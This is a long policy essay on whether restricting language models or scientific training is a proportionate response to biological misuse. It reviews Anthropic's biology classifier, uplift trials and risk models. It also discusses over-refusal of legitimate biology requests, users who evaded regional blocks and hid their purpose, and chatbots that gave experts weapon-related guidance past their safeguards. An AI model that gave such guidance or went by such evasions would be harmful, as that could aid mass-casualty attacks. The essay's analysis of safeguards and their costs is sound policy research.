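# Whether restricting language models or scientific training is a proportionate response to the risk of biological misuse

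## The dispute and the tests of a proportionate restriction

Dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, is common in biology. Scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research that isolated the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. Arguments about controlling such work used to concern laboratories, journals and funding agencies. They now also concern language models, because a chatbot can explain much of professional biology to anyone who asks, and the companies that make chatbots must decide which questions to answer.

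Suppose two people ask a chatbot why some respiratory viruses spread easily from person to person while their close relatives do not. One is a student revising for an exam, and the other hopes to start an epidemic. Their requests are identical, so a filter that checks only the text has to treat them alike. A refusal would slightly set back the student's education. It would also hinder the attacker, but how much depends on what else an attack requires and where else he could find the answer.

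Anthropic faced a version of this choice when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. A safety classifier, a separate system that flags or blocks risky requests and answers, passed these queries to a less capable model instead of refusing them, which is called a fallback. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had expected this to frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because misuse could be catastrophic. In August it retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. After that change, the student would probably get an answer from Fable 5, but a professional virologist would still get many of her answers from the weaker model because Anthropic counts virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use.

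### What a chatbot adds to a library

Most of what a chatbot can tell someone about viruses is already in print. The relevant risk for policy is therefore the marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing sources and tools already make possible. Researchers try to estimate it by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a language model than with the internet alone.

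Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, explained why the same information might be more useful coming from a language model than from a search engine. A search engine returns documents, and the reader has to know which ones to look for and how they fit together. A language model can combine sources, answer a narrow follow-up question and adjust the answer to what the user already knows. It may also help someone work out why an experiment failed. That could weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge, the practical skill and judgement that people gain from laboratory work and find hard to put into writing.

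Past weapons programmes repeatedly ran into that barrier. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, also tried to make an anthrax weapon. Its lead researcher had a doctorate in virology and access to the relevant protocols, but he failed, most likely because he lacked tacit knowledge. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a food microbiologist who tried to learn about anthrax as he went along. Sandbrink thought that tailored advice could have helped Aum's researcher succeed where he was stuck, but left open whether written instructions can do as much for a person with little laboratory experience, which is the harder and more important case.

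He also worried that chatbots might make biological weapons look easier to make than they are, tempting more people to try. Al-Qaeda began to pursue anthrax seriously only after American officials had spoken publicly about the danger of bioterrorism. If that history is a guide, prominent warnings about AI and bioweapons could also encourage attempts.

Opinions still differ considerably on the size of the effect. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says that language models provide meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked: Why are Attacks So Rare?* and was more reassured, concluding that biological weapons are hard to make and that near-term AI may change that less than headlines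 suggest.

Sandbrink was worried about biological design tools as well as language models. These tools are trained on biological data such as genetic sequences, and scientists use them to design proteins or other biological agents. He argued that language models mainly let more people do what experts can already do, while design tools mainly let the most capable groups do things that nobody could do before, including, at the extreme, creating pathogens worse than anything in nature.

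A few rich companies train the leading language models, which makes it feasible to control who uses them, but academic groups build many of the design tools and publish them openly. A rule written for chatbots would not cover most of those tools.

Sandbrink expected this distinction to blur, and it has. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed protein binders, proteins made to attach to a chosen target, against 14 targets, as Axios reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Designing binders is an ordinary and valuable step in drug development. Restricting a general-purpose model therefore now restricts some work that was done with specialised software three years earlier, so the restriction could prevent more misuse but also hinders more legitimate research.

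### Restricting models and restricting people

Developers can act at several points. They can remove hazardous material from the data before they train a model, so that the model never learns it (pretraining data filtering). They can put a classifier between the model and the user. They can limit restricted capabilities to people or organisations whose identity and purpose they have checked (trusted access). They can also decline to release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because they cannot recall it afterwards. The persistent drawback of most of these measures is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless or legitimate requests.

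The other kind of restriction applies to people. Governments and universities can limit who studies or trains in certain fields, which experiments receive money or approval, and what researchers may publish. These limits often target gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced property, such as easier spread. A bar on training affects far fewer people than a chatbot filter does, but it can prevent them from ever starting a career in the field. The filter slightly inconveniences a very large number of people, who can still consult libraries and supervisors.

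Some controls restrict neither language models nor scientific training. In DNA synthesis screening, for example, the makers of synthetic DNA check what customers order and who they are. A student who only wants to understand a virus never encounters this screening, so it is an important point of comparison for the other controls.

### The freedoms at stake

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty protecting the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, reads that right broadly in its *General comment No. 25* (2020). Under this reading, everyone, including amateurs, is entitled to take part in science as well as to receive products of it such as vaccines and fertilisers. Researchers are free to choose their aims and methods, to cooperate across borders and, in principle, to publish. The committee gives barriers to scientific education and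 information as an example of a backward step, and it presumes such steps impermissible unless a state shows that they are necessary and proportionate.

A state may limit these freedoms by law, for the general welfare, if it chooses the least restrictive means that would reasonably work and the burdens do not outweigh the benefits. The committee sets a higher standard, a "strict burden of justification", for limits on the content of research.

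These rules bind states that have joined the treaty. The United States has signed but never ratified it, and a company's decision about what its product will answer is not a state measure in any country. So no court is likely to review the Fable 5 classifier under this treaty. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report: could AI + synthetic biology = bioweapons?*, complained that no legal guardrails back Anthropic's voluntary blocking of worrying biology requests. The treaty's legal test is still a sensible way to judge the classifier, because a block on a popular model can burden as many people as a statute does.

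### The four tests

Judges apply a test called proportionality once someone has made a preliminary case that a government measure infringes a right. *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) traces the test's spread from Germany to nearly every effective system of constitutional justice by the end of the 1990s. The United States is a partial exception, although its "strict scrutiny" test, under which the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored measure, is closely related. The full proportionality test has four steps, and judges strike down a measure that fails any of them.

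**A legitimate aim.** Preventing mass killing is obviously a legitimate aim, and some courts, including those of the European Union, normally skip this step. It is useful here because anyone proposing a restriction must name the attacker and the attack. An August 2026 report by analysts at RAND, an American policy research organisation, covered only events roughly ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). A restriction that is justified against a catastrophe of that size may be far too severe if the realistic threat is a small local attack.

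**The restriction must make a real contribution to its aim.** Courts require only that the means be rationally related to the goal. A refusal may fail even this test, because an attacker can look elsewhere. Refusing to give an answer that is in a standard textbook hinders only students. If another developer offers an equally capable open-weight model, the refusal hinders only people who don't know about it.

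The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists the need for laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental validation as barriers to misuse that remain but are weakening. Withholding an explanation does little to stop someone whose main obstacle is the lack of a laboratory.

**No less burdensome way.** Stone Sweet and Mathews describe this step as the stricter one, and the Fable 5 episode shows why. If Anthropic could cut biology fallbacks by 85% and still, by its own account, catch harmful and dual-use research requests, then a better classifier could have provided the same safety without most of the original blocking. Anthropic's answer is that it did not yet have that classifier. The alternative at launch was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. That is a reasonable defence, but the mildest workable measure one month may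 not be the mildest the next, so a developer or government that restricts under pressure takes on a duty to keep looking for a less burdensome one.

Synthesis screening is a milder measure than limiting who may study virology. The Belfer Center notes that existing American rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private provider. A government that limited who may study virology while leaving that gap open would have trouble showing that it had tried the milder measure first.

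**The benefits must outweigh the burden.** This test weighs the harm a restriction prevents, a small and disputed probability of an enormous loss, against what science, teaching and medicine lose. Students lose explanations, clinicians lose second opinions, and vaccine researchers lose weeks of time. Some losses fall unevenly. Sandbrink warned that checks on scientists' credentials could shut out researchers who work outside well-known universities.

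The procedure makes the decision-maker state the trade-off openly, but Stone Sweet and Mathews stress that it does not supply the answer here. Critics complain both that judges sacrifice rights when balancing them against other interests and that they take over policymaking.

The precautionary principle, which tells governments to act against unacceptable harm before the science is certain, does not settle the dispute. The UN committee gives the principle only qualified support, applying it fairly freely to the uses of science but insisting that limits on research itself meet the ordinary conditions. Chatbots are hard to classify under this distinction because they are products of science and are also becoming the place where many people learn it.

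### Three positions

Those who would restrict by default point out that some mistakes are irreversible. A developer can later loosen an over-strict filter but cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Sandbrink argued in 2023 that waiting for more evidence was not a viable strategy, and that models for the general public do not need to instruct anyone in dual-use experiments. Guerra (2026) similarly argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that defences should be in place before anyone demonstrates the capability.

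A second group would restrict narrowly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which draws on a roundtable of more than 50 experts, offers access rules graded by risk and stronger DNA synthesis screening as policy options. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND report, told Axios that scientists should have tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse, and that governments should pay for large new collections of the data needed to develop cures. This approach aims to restrict a few capabilities and leave the rest of biology alone, which requires identifying those capabilities in advance.

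The third position is to keep knowledge open and prepare for its misuse. Its supporters argue that information will spread anyway, and that detection, vaccines and protective equipment also help against natural outbreaks. Recent arguments for stronger defences support this position. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) calls for at least as much attention to how AI can expand the solutions as to how it threatens biosecurity, and a Belfer Center project led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall proposes a strategy of *Deterrence by Resilience*. These arguments are compatible with some restrictions. RAND's analysts, for example, treat public health preparedness as a deterrent and also recommend access controls.

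### Three kinds of actor

The strength of each position depends heavily on who the attacker is. RAND used six attacker profiles, and three are enough to show where restrictions succeed and where they fail.

An untrained individual lacks the knowledge, practical skill and materials needed for a biological attack, and usually the patience. Sandbrink considered access controls well suited to less sophisticated actors, who tend to be opportunistic and are unlikely to get around them. RAND's analysts concluded that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker. The case for filtering public chatbots is strongest for untrained individuals, provided that a chatbot's help would have made the difference.

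Trained scientists are harder to deal with because both they and their requests can look ordinary. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked accounts over research that could support biological weapons. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the people involved were working scientists, and that one request was for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Over 30 days Anthropic counted about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity, but it could not be certain whether anyone intended harm.

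Some of these users had bypassed regional blocks and disguised their purpose, which is suspicious, but a scientist in an excluded country who wanted a good tool might do the same. Limits on training come too late for people already trained. Many of them will also pass identity checks, because their credentials are real. Sandbrink preferred to use intelligence and police work against skilled groups outside government, because repeated rounds of design and testing leave traces.

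A state programme has its own scientists and laboratories. RAND's analysts concluded that defenders mostly cannot block such a programme and have to deter it. To do so, Sandbrink suggested stronger norms against biological weapons, a way to verify compliance with the treaty that bans them, and better methods of tracing an attack to its source. These suggestions did not include restrictions on students or chatbot users.

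Anthropic nonetheless defends its biology safeguards by citing state programmes, quoting an American intelligence assessment that several governments probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons work. Sandbrink's reasoning implies that state programmes are the weakest justification for restricting access. The argument is stronger if, as Anthropic maintains, Fable 5 can do things that these programmes could not find elsewhere, because then even a well-funded laboratory could benefit from it. That advantage would disappear once a rival released an equally capable model without the same safeguards.

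## Measuring what language models add to people's abilities

A chatbot's refusal protects people only if its answer would have helped an attacker. The quickest way to test this is to give the model an exam. Having people write plans with and without a model takes longer, and having beginners attempt laboratory work takes longer still. The results look contradictory at first, partly because these methods test different abilities and partly because models have improved faster than anyone can run a careful trial.

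### Exams for models

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, designed the best-known exam, the Virology Capabilities Test. It covers troubleshooting in a virology laboratory, and a candidate must pick out every true statement from a list to get the mark. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts that model, OpenAI's o3, ahead of 94% of the virologists. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Claude went from scoring below the experts on this test to comfortably above them within a year.

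Companies used to rely on low exam scores to help rule out danger. They can no longer do so because models now beat the experts, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), whose laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is the largest so far, point out that experts write the exam questions in the vocabulary of the field, so the model starts with a clear account of the problem. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and may not notice when the model's answer is wrong.

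Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that the danger is already real. They want better benchmarks that check whether a model can guide someone through the parts of a task that determine whether it succeeds. These would be an improvement, but they would still test the model rather than the person using it.

### Written plans

In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had suggested candidate pathogens and ways to get hold of them. The exercise attracted a lot of attention, but it had no comparison group, so it didn't measure how much the chatbots added to what the same students could have found in an hour with a search engine.

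Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) added the missing comparison with internet access alone in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study. They had researchers play attackers in teams of three and gave each team one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others each also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts in biology and security then rated each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale.

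Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly two times in three (p = 0.64). None of the plans counted as satisfactory.

This was a reasonable first study, but a weak basis for reassurance even then. The main comparison included only four teams that used the internet without a model, and Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams mattered more than access to a model. The best plan came from an extra team that was expert with chatbots and had no background in biology. The researchers attributed that team's success to diligent reading of published papers. However, fewer experts had scored its plan, and the plan had not gone through a discussion that lowered the other teams' scores.

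One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. A model that refuses to help will show little uplift, so part of the null result may be evidence that refusals work, and that part can't be used to argue that they are unnecessary.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted RAND's conclusion as a flat statement that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state group. RAND's data did not support a claim that strong, and the report's key findings included a warning that the team had not measured how far the models fell short of being useful.

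OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. It reported that people with GPT-4 did slightly better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In a trial reported in 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the results. People using Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic attributes the contrast with RAND's result to two years of progress. Progress probably explains most of the difference, but Anthropic had also removed the model's safeguards, so its participants did not face the refusals that had frustrated some of RAND's. RAND's trial therefore comes closer to measuring what a member of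 the public could get from a product, while Anthropic's measures how much the underlying model could help someone who got past its safeguards.

In both cases the output was a document. A plan that graders rate highly can still fail at the first practical step, and it would be unethical to test one by carrying it out.

### Putting people back into the exam

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, a test that falls between a written exam and a test of laboratory skill. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest set. Some could use several leading models from the first half of 2025, and others had only the internet.

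The odds of a novice answering correctly were 4.16 times as high with models as without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This ratio makes the change sound a little larger than it was. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models still got most answers wrong. Professionals find these questions hard too. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts scored 22.2%, while novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores.

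Fifty-seven people took part, but the results for six of the eight sets come from only ten of them, who alternated between using a model and working without one. They knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. These problems could shift the estimate, but they are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The exception was one set, a long virology design problem, on which the internet group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%. Every participant had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' advantage because nobody had to search the literature. An omission in the instructions and some refusals make that result harder to interpret. If Zhang and colleagues are right, though, part of what a model adds is finding and recognising the right source, and that part is smaller for anyone who already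 has a good supervisor or reading list.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices using them, so many participants would have gained marks by copying the model's answer. Measured uplift therefore depends on how well people use the tools, and could rise with practice even if the models stayed the same.

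### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The studies above involved no hands-on work. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no uplift from Claude, but mainly because all the participants did surprisingly well.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similarly small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a common task that takes about three days. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. The groups would have tied if one fewer person had succeeded with ChatGPT and one more with only the internet.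 Staff also helped people who got stuck.

The Los Alamos team learned more from watching the participants than from the count. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The version in the final study avoided that mistake, but reading its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs should focus on recording where people get stuck, because participants vary too much for small trials to give a reliable figure.

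A much larger trial, by Hong and colleagues, ran in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It involved 153 people, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They turned off the models' safety classifiers so that these would not mask what the models could do.

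Participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Before the researchers formed the groups, everyone had safety training and a four-hour course in using language models. The laboratory was fully equipped, but staff gave participants goals without teaching them how to do the work, and the inventory included materials they did not need. Together, the five tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

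Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, or 5.2%. Five of the 76 without models did so, or 6.6%.

Most of the other differences favoured the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5%, which was statistically significant. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

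Hong and colleagues then divided the work into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each step except the final step of DNA assembly. The researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

They also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical analysis, which they designed after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that models multiply a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which means that if the assumptions of the analysis hold, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range. Models most likely give beginners a modest benefit, but they may give none or even slightly reduce the chance of success.

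### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the core tasks. If two more model users had finished them, their group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8% compared with 6.6%.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that so few people finished all three core tasks because the chances of completing each one multiply. If the tasks were independent and each had a 40% chance of success, a participant would complete all three only about 6% of the time. With roughly 76 people in each group, that would mean about five successes per group, so one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

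The estimate from the main comparison is very imprecise. The confidence interval for the ratio of core-task completion rates, with a model versus without, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs would detect a true doubling of a beginner's odds of finishing only 36% of the time. They had planned for far more successes, assuming that 18.8% would finish without a model and 40.4% with one.

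The trial is evidence against large effects. Biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish, and both predictions were much too high. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat as a result. The small number who finished is hard to reconcile with the belief that the models of mid-2025 made a beginner five times as likely to succeed at this kind of work.

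The figures are harder to apply to a real attacker. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project, so their task was easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home. Many also made poor use of the models. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph is often the easiest way to show that something looks wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the model group's trust in its models fell over time. A patient attacker who was good with chatbots might have got more help from them.

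### Bad advice

Some readers took the trial as proof that beginners fail because they lack practical skill, which no chatbot can supply. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested that explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They used the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to closely examine one decision in the DNA assembly task, in which participants chose materials from a supplied set and a method for combining them. This takes no manual skill and can be done entirely at a computer, so a good model should have helped a great deal.

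Of the 77 people who had language models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to complete the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

The notebooks, however, suggested that many people had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the last attempt, only 33 were using the right materials, and only 29 of those were also using the right method. On this count, 12 of the 29 people who started the hands-on work with a sound design succeeded (41%), about twice the rate implied by the earlier count of 12 out of 56 (21%).

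The transcripts showed that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too, finding that people with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to get them right. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions, which are common among beginners, much better.

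The reanalysis's figure of 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who chose well may have been more capable in general, and some of those who chose badly would have failed at the lab work anyway. Testing a newer model on an old problem also does not show how a beginner would fare with it over eight weeks. SecureBio also has a position in this dispute, since its researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had argued a week earlier in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people rely too much on inexperience as a safeguard. But the counts come from the participants' own notebooks and do not depend on that view.

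The cause of the failures matters more for policy than the failure rate. Inexperience will hold beginners back as long as the work must be done by hand, though robots may remove that requirement. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. Bad advice from models is a temporary obstacle, because developers are trying to eliminate it for every user. A government that relaxed its rules because of the 2025 result would be relying partly on model errors that developers have since corrected.

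All of these laboratory trials used models from 2025 or earlier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small planning trial of newer models in November, in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection compared its own model, Beam, with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and graded the plans on 14 points that a workable protocol would have to cover. It concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

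That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and comparing two models with each other does not show how either compares with a search engine. The comparison does suit the question the company had to answer, because if people can already use Kimi K3, the marginal risk of releasing Beam is whatever risk Beam adds beyond Kimi K3. Reflection says it has started laboratory trials for more capable models, and those trials should be more useful.

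### The sceptics' case

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) set out the most thorough sceptical argument in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They found that the studies available at the end of 2024 were few, small and often vague about their methods. The MIT exercise had no internet-only comparison group, and the studies that had one found no statistically significant uplift. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in most of the studies. They concluded that popular fears went further than the science supported.

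Peppin and colleagues also argued that researchers were wrong to focus on finding information, which is an early stage of an attack. An attacker also has to obtain materials, make a live agent, grow it, test it and release it, and at the time nobody had studied how better information affected these later stages. Peppin's group wanted risk assessments to cover every stage, and wanted more attention paid to models built specifically for biology.

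The first part of this case, that no controlled study shows significant uplift, is no longer true. The planning and computer-based trials of 2025 and 2026 found large differences that the early ones had not.

The argument about the chain has held up much better. About 94% of Active Site's participants failed at a simplified version of one part of the chain, even though they had a complete laboratory and no need to hide. People who quote the 4.16 figure as a measure of attack risk ignore every step after the computer work.

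The chain argument can also mislead, because a long chain makes the starting probability very low but does not make help with one stage harmless. If an attack requires every stage to succeed, doubling the chance of success at one stage doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, unless another stage is certain to fail. Sceptics and those who are worried could accept the same uplift figure and still disagree about whether doubling a tiny probability is a serious concern, and no uplift trial can settle that disagreement.

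Both sides have some stake in the findings. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* had among its authors three people who worked at Cohere and one who worked at Mistral, both of which develop language models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the Active Site trial, and Anthropic co-sponsored it.

### Uplift for people who already know biology

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns novices, who are the easiest people to recruit for studies and perhaps the least likely to succeed at biological misuse. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university biology to gain more from a model than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and notice bad answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

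A small relative improvement for a capable person can matter more than a large one for a beginner. For example, multiplying a beginner's 0.1% chance of success by 1.4 adds 0.04 percentage points, while multiplying a specialist's 50% chance by 1.1 adds 5 percentage points. Beginners vastly outnumber specialists, which makes improvements for them matter more in total, but most beginners will never attempt misuse.

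The few results on experts suggest that models help them somewhat. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.88 points higher out of ten for accuracy with the model, and students scored 0.25 points higher, although the overall effect was not statistically significant. The difference was clearer in Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, where biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written protocol task with a model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, though no plan was fully viable.

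These were again exercises on paper. Chan and colleagues describe the closest thing to laboratory evidence, a demonstration in which junior researchers successfully edited genes with the help of CRISPR-GPT, a system built around a language model. It shows that a model can help people with some training do real work, but not how much they would have achieved without it.

Most of the public alarm in 2026 came from a different kind of evidence, the conversations experts had with chatbots while testing them for AI companies. The experts gave The New York Times more than a dozen of these conversations for its April article *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said one chatbot had explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and then planned its release, answering questions he had not thought to ask. He was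 so shaken that he went for a walk. A scientist in the Midwest received 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The instructions contained mistakes, but he thought they could still help someone significantly.

The companies replied that the conversations lacked enough detail to let anyone cause harm. Readers cannot check this, because the newspaper rightly withheld the most dangerous parts.

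The transcripts show that safeguards on public products had gaps. They are weaker evidence of uplift, because they have no comparison group and the people asking the questions were among the best qualified in the world to do so. Relman could tell that an answer was good because he already knew the field. A beginner who received the same answer among several bad ones might not have known which to trust, as Active Site's participants often did not.

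The transcripts are more worrying as evidence about experts, though. The New York Times showed them to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said that for experienced people the hard part is often turning a virus into a weapon rather than making it, and that some of the logistical suggestions could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, which he compared to taking apart a Swiss watch and reassembling it. But he was concerned about what experienced people could do with AI.

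In at least one reported case, a trained person turned to a chatbot for help. In August 2025, police in Gujarat, India, arrested a physician and accused him of trying to extract a plant toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. An investigator told The New York Times that he had sought advice from ChatGPT and from AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. The case shows that people with violent aims will ask chatbots for help, but nobody outside the investigation can say whether the answers helped him more than a library would have.

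If the experts are right about where the danger lies, trials with beginners will detect it late. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year of concentrated work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Its co-author at METR wants similar trials about twice a year, and wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. Trials with specialists are much harder to run, partly because specialists are difficult to recruit. Beginners following a standard procedure either get the known result or they don't, but there is no agreed way to score a team of specialists working on something new. Letting the specialists carry out their work could also create the hazard that the trial was supposed to measure.

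## Estimating the harm prevented and deciding when to act

An uplift trial measures how well people perform a task. Anyone deciding whether to restrict a model needs to weigh the number of deaths the restriction would probably prevent against its drawbacks. Estimating that number from trial results requires several assumptions, and there is very little evidence for some of them.

### From an ability to a death toll

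Righetti (2025), of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, made one of the few explicit attempts to estimate the harm that restrictions could prevent, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He considered only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and start when "lone wolves" release an engineered virus. He defined lone wolves as one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He left out state programmes, larger groups and agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax.

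His model multiplies six numbers. The first is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. The next two are the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory and the share of those who could also do it in the real world, where they would have to obtain materials and avoid the police. Multiplying these three gives the number of capable people. The last three are the share of capable people who would try in a given year, the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The result is an average number of deaths per year, though nearly every year would have none.

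Without strong help from AI, Righetti estimated that 89,000 people could make such a virus, that the chance of a lone-wolf epidemic was 0.15% a year, and that expected deaths were about 2,000 a year. He then imagined models that helped with both laboratory work and planning. In this scenario an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza, and experts would judge their attack plans satisfactory. The number of capable people rose to 981,000, the annual chance to 1.05% and expected deaths to 14,000. (These totals come from simulations that vary all the inputs, so multiplying the central estimates does not reproduce them exactly.)

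The number of capable people grew elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumed that the newly capable people were less likely to try. In his baseline, a laboratory biologist with a doctorate is ten times as likely as a science graduate to attempt to make a virus in a given year. If we multiply out his central estimates, the roughly 150,000 biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk. In the AI scenario they account for about a fifth, and science graduates for most of the rest. So on these figures, a filter designed to stop novices could prevent little harm until models can coach them, but a lot after that.

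Help with one stage of an attack can raise the overall chance of success slightly or greatly, depending on how many people would otherwise fail at that stage. Suppose an attack has three stages, with chances of success of 80%, 50% and 1%, which makes the overall chance 0.4%. A model that made the first stage certain to succeed would raise the overall chance only to 0.5%, while one that raised the last stage's chance to 10% would raise it to 4%.

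Changes can also compound. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only the rate at which they try, to one in a million. When he raised both, it exceeded 100,000. The two rates could well rise together if AI also leads more people to try, as Sandbrink feared.

Righetti estimated from past plots and a survey that each doubling of the time required halves the number of attackers still trying. Of those willing to spend a month, about a third would spend three months and 8% would spend a year. A model that helped only very persistent people would therefore help few attackers. This also makes the eight-week limit in the Active Site trial more realistic than it first appears.

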